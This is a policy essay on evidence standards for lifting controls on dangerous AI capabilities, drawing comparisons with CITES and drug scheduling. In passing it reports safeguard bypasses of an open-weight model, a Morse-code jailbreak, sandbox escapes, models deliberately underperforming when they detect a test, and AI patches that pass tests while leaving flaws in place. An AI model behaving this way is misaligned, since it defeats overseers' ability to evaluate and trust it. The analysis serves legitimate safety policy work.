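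If this is right, a listing for a fixed level of capability should be temporary from the start. The parties would keep it while defenders prepared, then remove it because the defences were ready or because the capability had spread anyway. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short, and that new techniques could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. The argument also covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that escape control.

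Later work supports Toner's doubts about permanent controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that AI lacks. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for training the largest models, but not for reproducing a capability once that has become cheap to do.

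The buffer is also short. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that an open-weight model released in June 2026 had cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model from February. That gap of about four months is at the lower end of the four to seven months that AISI measured.

### Have software defences caught up?

By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The total shows that people are finding flaws much faster, but it doesn't measure whether software is becoming safer. A recorded flaw may be trivial, already fixed or still open, and nobody knows how many remain to be found.

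Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The fall does not prove that defences improved, because a smaller share of a larger total can still be more flaws. For example, 1.9% of 50,000 is 950, while 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400.

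VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* offers a better comparison. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. This is good evidence that the surge in discoveries had not yet caused a surge in known attacks. However, the data end in June, when the most capable models were still under restricted access. They also don't show how many victims each flaw had, and one flaw in widely used software can do more damage than hundreds in obscure programs.

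Fixes are a more direct measure of defence. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and publishes a ledger of those flaws. By early November the ledger marked 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that only 15 of those fixes had appeared since September.

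The figure of 217 is too low. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that Anthropic separately counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, and that neither number includes what companies such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own software. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The table compares the May dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), with the November version (Anthropic 2026).

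| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled in less than six months, but the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog is harmless. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess. But false alarms also take up the time of the people who write fixes. Anthropic is also short of reviewers. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and checked about 6,000 of them, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

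None of these figures measures coverage, because a patch protects only those who install it. Large suppliers have clearly sped up. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Just Gave Defenders a Firehose. They’re Already Drowning* (2026) observes that cities, hospitals and utilities will receive safer software from such suppliers, but not the AI tools that helped produce it. Infosecurity Magazine has reported a finding by Moody's that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, which would use up most of a four-month buffer.

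By late 2026, the claim that defences had caught up was plausible for some large software companies, but not for the organisations where an attack could do the most harm.

### Would defences stay ahead without the control?

Even if defences caught up everywhere, attackers and defenders would both benefit from the next model. On CyberGym, an academic test of how well models find vulnerabilities, the best score rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Software that withstood every model available in 2025 could still contain many flaws that a 2026 model would find.

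There is a good argument that defences can last against a fixed level of capability. A model of a given strength can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program. Once the maintainers have fixed them all, an attacker with the same model should find little to exploit. Developers can also scan new code before they release it, which attackers usually cannot do.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers increasingly find the same flaws. This is some evidence that the supply of flaws is limited, because such overlap would be rare if the supply were practically endless. Ecologists use the same logic to estimate animal populations from how often they catch the same animal twice. If two independent searches each find 1,000 flaws and have 100 in common, such searches could find about 10,000 in total. If they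 have 500 in common, the total is only about 2,000. But similar models tend to find the same flaws, so the estimate is probably too low.

Rediscovery of a software flaw is dangerous until the fix arrives. Anthropic no longer expects flaws to stay private for months, so from January 2027 it will shorten its usual deadline before publishing serious ones from 90 days to 30. It will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. This is sensible, but some of the most important systems will stay vulnerable the longest.

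AI may also help less with fixing flaws than with finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious, complex vulnerabilities under varied conditions. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without breaking something. They often fixed only some of the affected code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult flaws are a small sample and newer models may do better, but the results are a reason not to assume that fixing will keep pace with discovery.

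The hardest problem is that defenders may be ahead only because of the control. After a new capability appears, they must find flaws in their software, fix them and install the fixes before attackers get the same capability. Suppose this work takes eight months, and attackers would ordinarily catch up in six, but the control delays them by another four. Defenders then finish two months early, and their defences look mature. If the parties lifted the control, attackers would have a new capability for two months before the defences were ready.

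This objection is strongest against deleting a whole category, because defenders would then have to get ahead of attackers again with every new model. Raising the threshold would be safer, provided defenders had first dealt with the flaws that newly released models could find. The parties should also leave a margin for techniques that improve models already in circulation.

### Biology: slower defences and wider gaps

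Biological defences usually take longer because people have to make and distribute physical things. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and building the capacity to scale up vaccine production quickly.

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium promise to do both, and the consortium has estimated that they account for about 80% of world capacity. Even if that estimate is right and every member screens perfectly, a customer refused by a member can try a company outside the group, so screening 80% of capacity may prevent much less than 80% of the harm.

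Covid-19 shows the difference between having a vaccine and being protected by it. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. By the end of 2021, more than half the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. By then, the Omicron variant was also making existing vaccines less effective against infection. AI may speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time.

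Defences can also decay after they succeed. Most countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination after the disease was eradicated, so most people born since then have no immunity. Before removing a biological capability on this ground, the parties would need evidence that governments will keep paying for screening, stockpiles and spare vaccine capacity in years without an outbreak.

### Giving defenders access first

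The parties could let defenders use a listed capability before anyone else. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it offered Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing. At the time it said that no company had safeguards good enough to release such models broadly, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The head start lasted about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says the head start let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, offered similar abilities to everyone.

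In November Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that the new model is better at finding vulnerabilities. Under a treaty, this arrangement would exempt certain users while the capability stayed listed. The arrangement is largely reversible, like other access through a company's own servers.

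Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, also gave defenders a head start, but a much shorter one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model for two weeks before Z.ai released the weights. Partners could find flaws in that time, but most organisations could not have installed the fixes, and Z.ai cannot recall the weights. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, so independent tests would be more persuasive.

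The researcher Nathan Lambert said that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

Staged access also lets the company decide who counts as a defender, and its choices may favour large customers over a small water utility or a hospital in a poor country. In October Anthropic reorganised its programmes into three access tiers, but Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* quotes experts who still saw fixing flaws as the main bottleneck. A utility without security engineers will gain little from a better tool for finding flaws.

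A treaty could itself set the criteria for access, require developers to help pay for repairs, and make each wider release depend on how many critical systems had the fixes installed. That number would provide a way to measure Finke's condition of "progress in preparedness", and developers who wanted a wider market would have a reason to get more systems fixed.

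## What evidence a removal should require

Hospitals may suffer few attacks that use a listed AI capability because their defences work or because attackers cannot get the capability. The number of attacks would be low either way, but lifting the control would be safe only in the first case. The parties therefore need more than the evidence they gather while a control is in force to judge whether they still need it.

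### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test compares *h*, the yearly harm the parties expect if they keep a control, with *u*, the yearly harm they expect if they lift it. Lifting the control adds *u* − *h*, but the parties can observe only *h*. Ten attacks a year under a control might become eleven without it, or a thousand. CITES applies a version of this test when it forbids deleting a species from its lists if the species would soon qualify for listing again.

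IUCN's Green Status method turns the same idea into a score called Conservation Dependence. NECCA's *IUCN Red List*, a Greek government site, describes it as what would happen to a species over the next ten years if current conservation stopped. *Testing a global standard for quantifying species recovery and assessing conservation impact*, by Grace, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, applied the method to 181 species, using four measures of conservation's past and possible future effect. Fewer than 2% scored zero on all four. The method covers every kind of conservation, so a CITES review would need a narrower version that estimates what would happen if only the trade controls ended.

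### Evidence that can meet the test

The most direct evidence comes from places or periods without the control. The 2023 study that found a 66% rise in listed animal populations compared countries and species that CITES had covered for different lengths of time. The rise occurred in countries with thorough enforcement, whether the treaty restricted the trade or banned it. This helps the case for some downgrades, because it suggests a well-enforced Appendix II listing can protect a species about as well as an Appendix I listing.

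Such comparisons can mislead, though. Emory University (2022) describes research spanning nearly four decades on CITES trade bans for mammals and reptiles. Traders buy more in the run-up to a ban, so comparing the year before with the year after exaggerates how much the ban reduced trade. The bans also tended to help mammals and hurt reptiles, so an average across both groups doesn't accurately describe the effect on either.

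The lapse of a control can also provide a comparison. When the US control on geospatial software ended in January 2023, the software itself did not suddenly change, so officials could compare exports before and after that date, allowing for buyers who had waited for the control to end.

In a staged relaxation, the parties create their own comparison by lifting the control for one country, one group of users or a limited quantity. Kazakhstan's exports of saiga horn could provide such a comparison if researchers record poaching in Mongolia before and after the first shipments. But the effects of a small stage may differ from those of a large one. If a hundred vetted companies use an AI capability responsibly, that is little evidence about what criminals would do with it.

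Experiments are better at isolating what a capability adds. Two equally skilled teams of professional testers could attack a copy of a hospital's network, one with the listed system and one without it. The difference in damage would be an estimate of the system's effect, at least for attackers like them. For many other items, an experiment would be unethical or impossible.

When nobody can observe an item without its control, the parties need a model with stated assumptions. Earthmind's *Can biological evidence alone tell us how wildlife trade policies will work?* lists questions to answer with such a model about a new listing, including whether demand would move to other species and whether trade would become illegal. The same questions apply in reverse to a removal. *Reducing the uncertainty of CITES listing decisions* found that nearly half of proposals evaluated the policy's effects,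 but most overlooked market size, price trends and feedback effects. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School add that a new control can encourage harvesting by signalling that a species is scarce.

For an agreement limiting AI, Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. That is the right comparison, but the text would end the agreement if the risk were substantially lower with it in place. This is presumably a slip, since a lower risk would be the reason to keep the agreement. Finke also expects some governments to disagree with the council about which risks matter most, so the experts would have to publish their assumptions.

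### Should removal need stronger evidence than listing?

Some systems apply the same criteria to removing an item as to listing it. In draft guidelines for its drug reviews, WHO (2009) proposed that a change in a drug's control should get the same assessment as a first listing. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Listing Endangered and Threatened Species and Designating Critical Habitat* (2025) argues that the US Endangered Species Act requires the same criteria for delisting a species as for listing it. The two agencies proposed to stop naming recovery as a separate ground for delisting, because a recovered species no longer meets the definition of an endangered or threatened species. In June 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Listing Endangered and Threatened Species and Designating Critical Habitat* still named recovery as a separate ground.

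The case for requiring the same evidence for removal as for listing is that a list should contain the items that meet its criteria. If two species face the same risk but only one was listed in 1975, a stricter test for removal treats them differently because of an old decision. Governments may also hesitate to list anything if they expect removal to require far more proof.

Supporters of a stricter test for removal can reply that the evidence is worse at that stage, because it is hard to observe what would happen without the control while it is in place, and that some removals are irreversible. Repeated proposals also make a mistaken removal more likely. If reviewers wrongly approve 5% of unsafe removals, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one approval. Repeated listing proposals carry a similar risk, but the parties can usually undo a mistaken listing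 with less lasting damage.

The threshold formula, *K* / (*K* + *L*), settles much of this dispute. If it gives 2%, the parties should remove an item when the chance that it is hazardous is below 2%, and list one when the chance is above that. Removal and listing therefore use the same threshold, although the test for removal looks strict. WHO has a similar rule for convertible drugs. Under a 1954 resolution, if experts are unsure whether a substance is convertible, they treat it as convertible. This rule favours control for both listed and unlisted substances.

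The two thresholds should differ when the consequences of error differ. Suppose an uncontrolled hazard does 5 units of harm a year and an unnecessary control imposes a total burden of 1 unit. If the parties wrongly reject a listing and can reconsider it after three years, *L* is 15 and the threshold is about 6%. If they wrongly remove an item and need ten years to relist it, *L* is 50 and the threshold is about 2%, so the exit test should be stricter than the entry test. A reversion clause that restored the control within three years would bring the threshold back to 6%, unless the removal had released something irreversibly. The exit test should be more lenient than the entry test if the control proves more burdensome than the parties expected.

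The parties should allow for caution only once, whatever threshold they choose. If an expert believes that *q* is 1.5% but reports 3% to be safe, the item stays listed under a 2% threshold, even though that threshold already accounts for how bad a mistake would be. Extra data requirements can also count caution twice. If missing data leave *q* uncertain and high, the threshold will block removal without a separate rule.

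The United States removed the wood stork, a wading bird of the south-east, from its federal list in March 2026, using the same factors it uses to list a species. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Removal of the Southeast U.S. Distinct Population Segment of the Wood Stork* (2026), the population averaged about 11,200 nesting pairs, above the recovery plan's target of 10,000. But nests in southern Florida produced only about 0.8 chicks a year, against a target of 1.5. The agency delisted the stork anyway, explaining that storks now breed successfully much further north and that the target came from data on European white storks. These are good reasons, and outsiders could test them because the agency had published the target in advance.

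The agency also had to consider whether the stork would be safe without its listing. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) pointed out that a 2023 Supreme Court decision had cut back federal protection for wetlands, which storks need, and that a further cut was under consideration. The agency acknowledged the decision but replied that many of the wetlands that storks use were still protected and that suitable habitat was plentiful. It will monitor the birds for at least ten years. The population data are strong, but the forecast depends partly on rules that the agency does not control.

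### Why evidence about AI is harder to use

A capability test shows the minimum a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) explains that a company's result depends on its prompts, tools and budget, and that someone with better ones may get more out of the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, in which, on some tasks, such differences mattered much more than the model version. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release.

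A test that finds no harmful answers can still be informative, and Kaur (2026) calculates how informative in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 520 prompts will find nothing 59% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that below 5%. If the harmful answer comes once in 100 attempts, 299 prompts are enough. A clean test therefore gives good evidence against common failures but little against rare ones. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, so a set with many near-copies provides weaker evidence than its size suggests. The result applies to real use only if the prompts resemble what users and attackers will try.

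Testers can check their method with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Suppose a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were, and a *q* of 30% drops to about 4.5%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptably safe models, the same failure lowers *q* only to about 22%. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed against these models.

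Test results can also go out of date, and *Frontier Lag* treats a benchmark result as a snapshot. Even if the model stays the same, someone may build better tools for using it, so testers should repeat the main tests with current tools shortly before the parties vote. Even recent scores may not reflect how a model performs in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use.

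Money also affects the evidence, because a company that wants to sell a capability has a reason to pay for studies that find it harmless, and its rivals may want the opposite result. Kaur recommends that testers register in advance what they will test and how they will judge the results, and that independent bodies keep some test questions secret. Better reporting would also help. In nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of tests.

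People can hide incidents as well as stage them. Victims may also stay silent, and some models can deliberately do worse when they detect a test. Random audits of likely victims are harder to manipulate than voluntary reports.

### A worked example: finding software flaws without human help

This example is invented, including every number in it.

A treaty lists AI systems that can find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. The stated reason in the listing is that attackers would find flaws faster than hospitals and utilities could install fixes. Only licensed defenders may use a listed system. Three years later, the state where the largest developer is based proposes to delist systems no stronger than R, the best model at the time of the listing. It claims that defences are mature because defenders have had three years to fix the flaws R can find. Stronger systems would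 stay listed.

The state offers three pieces of evidence. Investigators have traced only 12 serious attacks to listed systems, although the parties had expected 60. The developer ran R on 200 widely used programs and found new serious flaws in 4 of them, compared with 90 three years earlier. Software suppliers report that 92% of their large customers have installed the fixes.

The treaty's secretariat pays an independent team to challenge this evidence. The team gives little weight to the attack count, because the control kept R from most attackers. It runs R with newer tools and finds new serious flaws in 18 of the 200 programs. As a positive control, it plants 50 flaws in test software. The developer's method finds 30 and the newer tools find 45, so the developer's original test probably missed many real flaws.

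Inspectors then visit a random sample of 500 hospitals and utilities and find the fixes installed at only 350, or 70%. The team also looks at a state outside the treaty, where anyone can buy a system like R. Serious attacks there rose from 10 to 14 a year per 1,000 hospitals, while in similar member states they rose from 10 to 11. This comparison is the only direct evidence of what happens without the control, and it may understate the effect because attackers in that state may prefer foreign targets.

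The parties agree to count the hazard as remaining if delisting would at least double serious attacks on hospitals and utilities within three years. A panel of experts with no financial ties to developers reviews all the evidence except the result of the test with newer tools. Their estimates of *q* range from 15% to 50%, with a median of 30%.

The experts had agreed in advance that the software would pass if R found new serious flaws in fewer than 10% of the programs. They judged that it would pass 80% of the time if the hazard had gone and 20% of the time if it remained. R found such flaws in 18 of the 200 programs, or 9%, so the software passed. A pass divides the odds that the hazard remains by four, which lowers the median to about 10% and the range to 4% to 20%. Because the software passed so narrowly, the parties should take the upper end of that range seriously.

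The parties have three options. Keeping the listing would cause a loss of 1 if the hazard is gone. Delisting would let developers publish the weights, and would cause a loss of 30 if the hazard remains. A conditional downgrade would let developers sell access from their own servers, with identity checks and monitoring, but not publish the weights. It would cause a loss of 0.3 if the hazard is gone, because some burden would remain, and a loss of only 3 if the hazard remains, because the parties could withdraw access.

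| Chance that the hazard remains | Expected loss: keep the listing | Expected loss: conditional downgrade | Expected loss: delist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.57 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 6.00 |

Delisting is the worst option across the whole range and would be better than the downgrade only if *q* were below about 1.1%. The downgrade is better than keeping the listing until *q* reaches about 19%, so the most pessimistic expert has a slight case for waiting. The parties choose the downgrade because it gains much more at 10% than it loses at 20%.

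The full control returns within seven days, without a vote, if any of these things happens:

- In a quarterly random sample, fewer than 65% of hospitals and utilities have installed the fixes.
- A test with current tools finds new serious flaws in 10% or more of the programs.
- Developers' monitoring reports are more than 30 days late.

If attacks rise above 13 a year per 1,000 hospitals, developers must stop accepting new customers for 60 days while investigators look for the cause. This consequence is milder because someone could stage a rise in attacks. A levy on sales pays for the samples, tests and investigations. The parties will review the downgrade after 18 months and decide about the weights separately.

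### What a removal file should contain

- **Every ground for the listing, with an answer to each.** Evidence that chewing coca leaf does little harm did not answer WHO's point that people can make cocaine from it.
- **An estimate of the harm without the control, with its assumptions.** Governments still dispute whether the 2008 ivory sale increased poaching because they cannot agree on what would have happened without it.
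- **Any other rules that the removal relies on.** The wood stork's wetlands lost some of their protection while the agency was considering its delisting.
- **Evidence against removal.** The Code of Federal Regulations asks petitioners for a balanced account that includes facts against their claims. Namibia's case for selling rhino horn was weaker because it had not reported its stockpiles for two years.
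- **The date, tools, sample size, positive control and funder of each test.** CyberGym scores have risen so quickly that an undated result is of little use.
- **An independent challenge with its own budget.** At least eight CITES reviews never happened because nobody volunteered to do them.
- **A range for *q*, and the costs used to set the threshold.** States that agree on *q* may still vote differently because they disagree about the cost of a mistake.
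- **A comparison with a downgrade.** In the invented example, the downgrade had a lower expected loss than delisting at every estimate in the experts' range.
- **Triggers for restoring the control, and the staff and money to monitor them.** The UN sanctions on Iran returned without a working panel of experts to monitor them.
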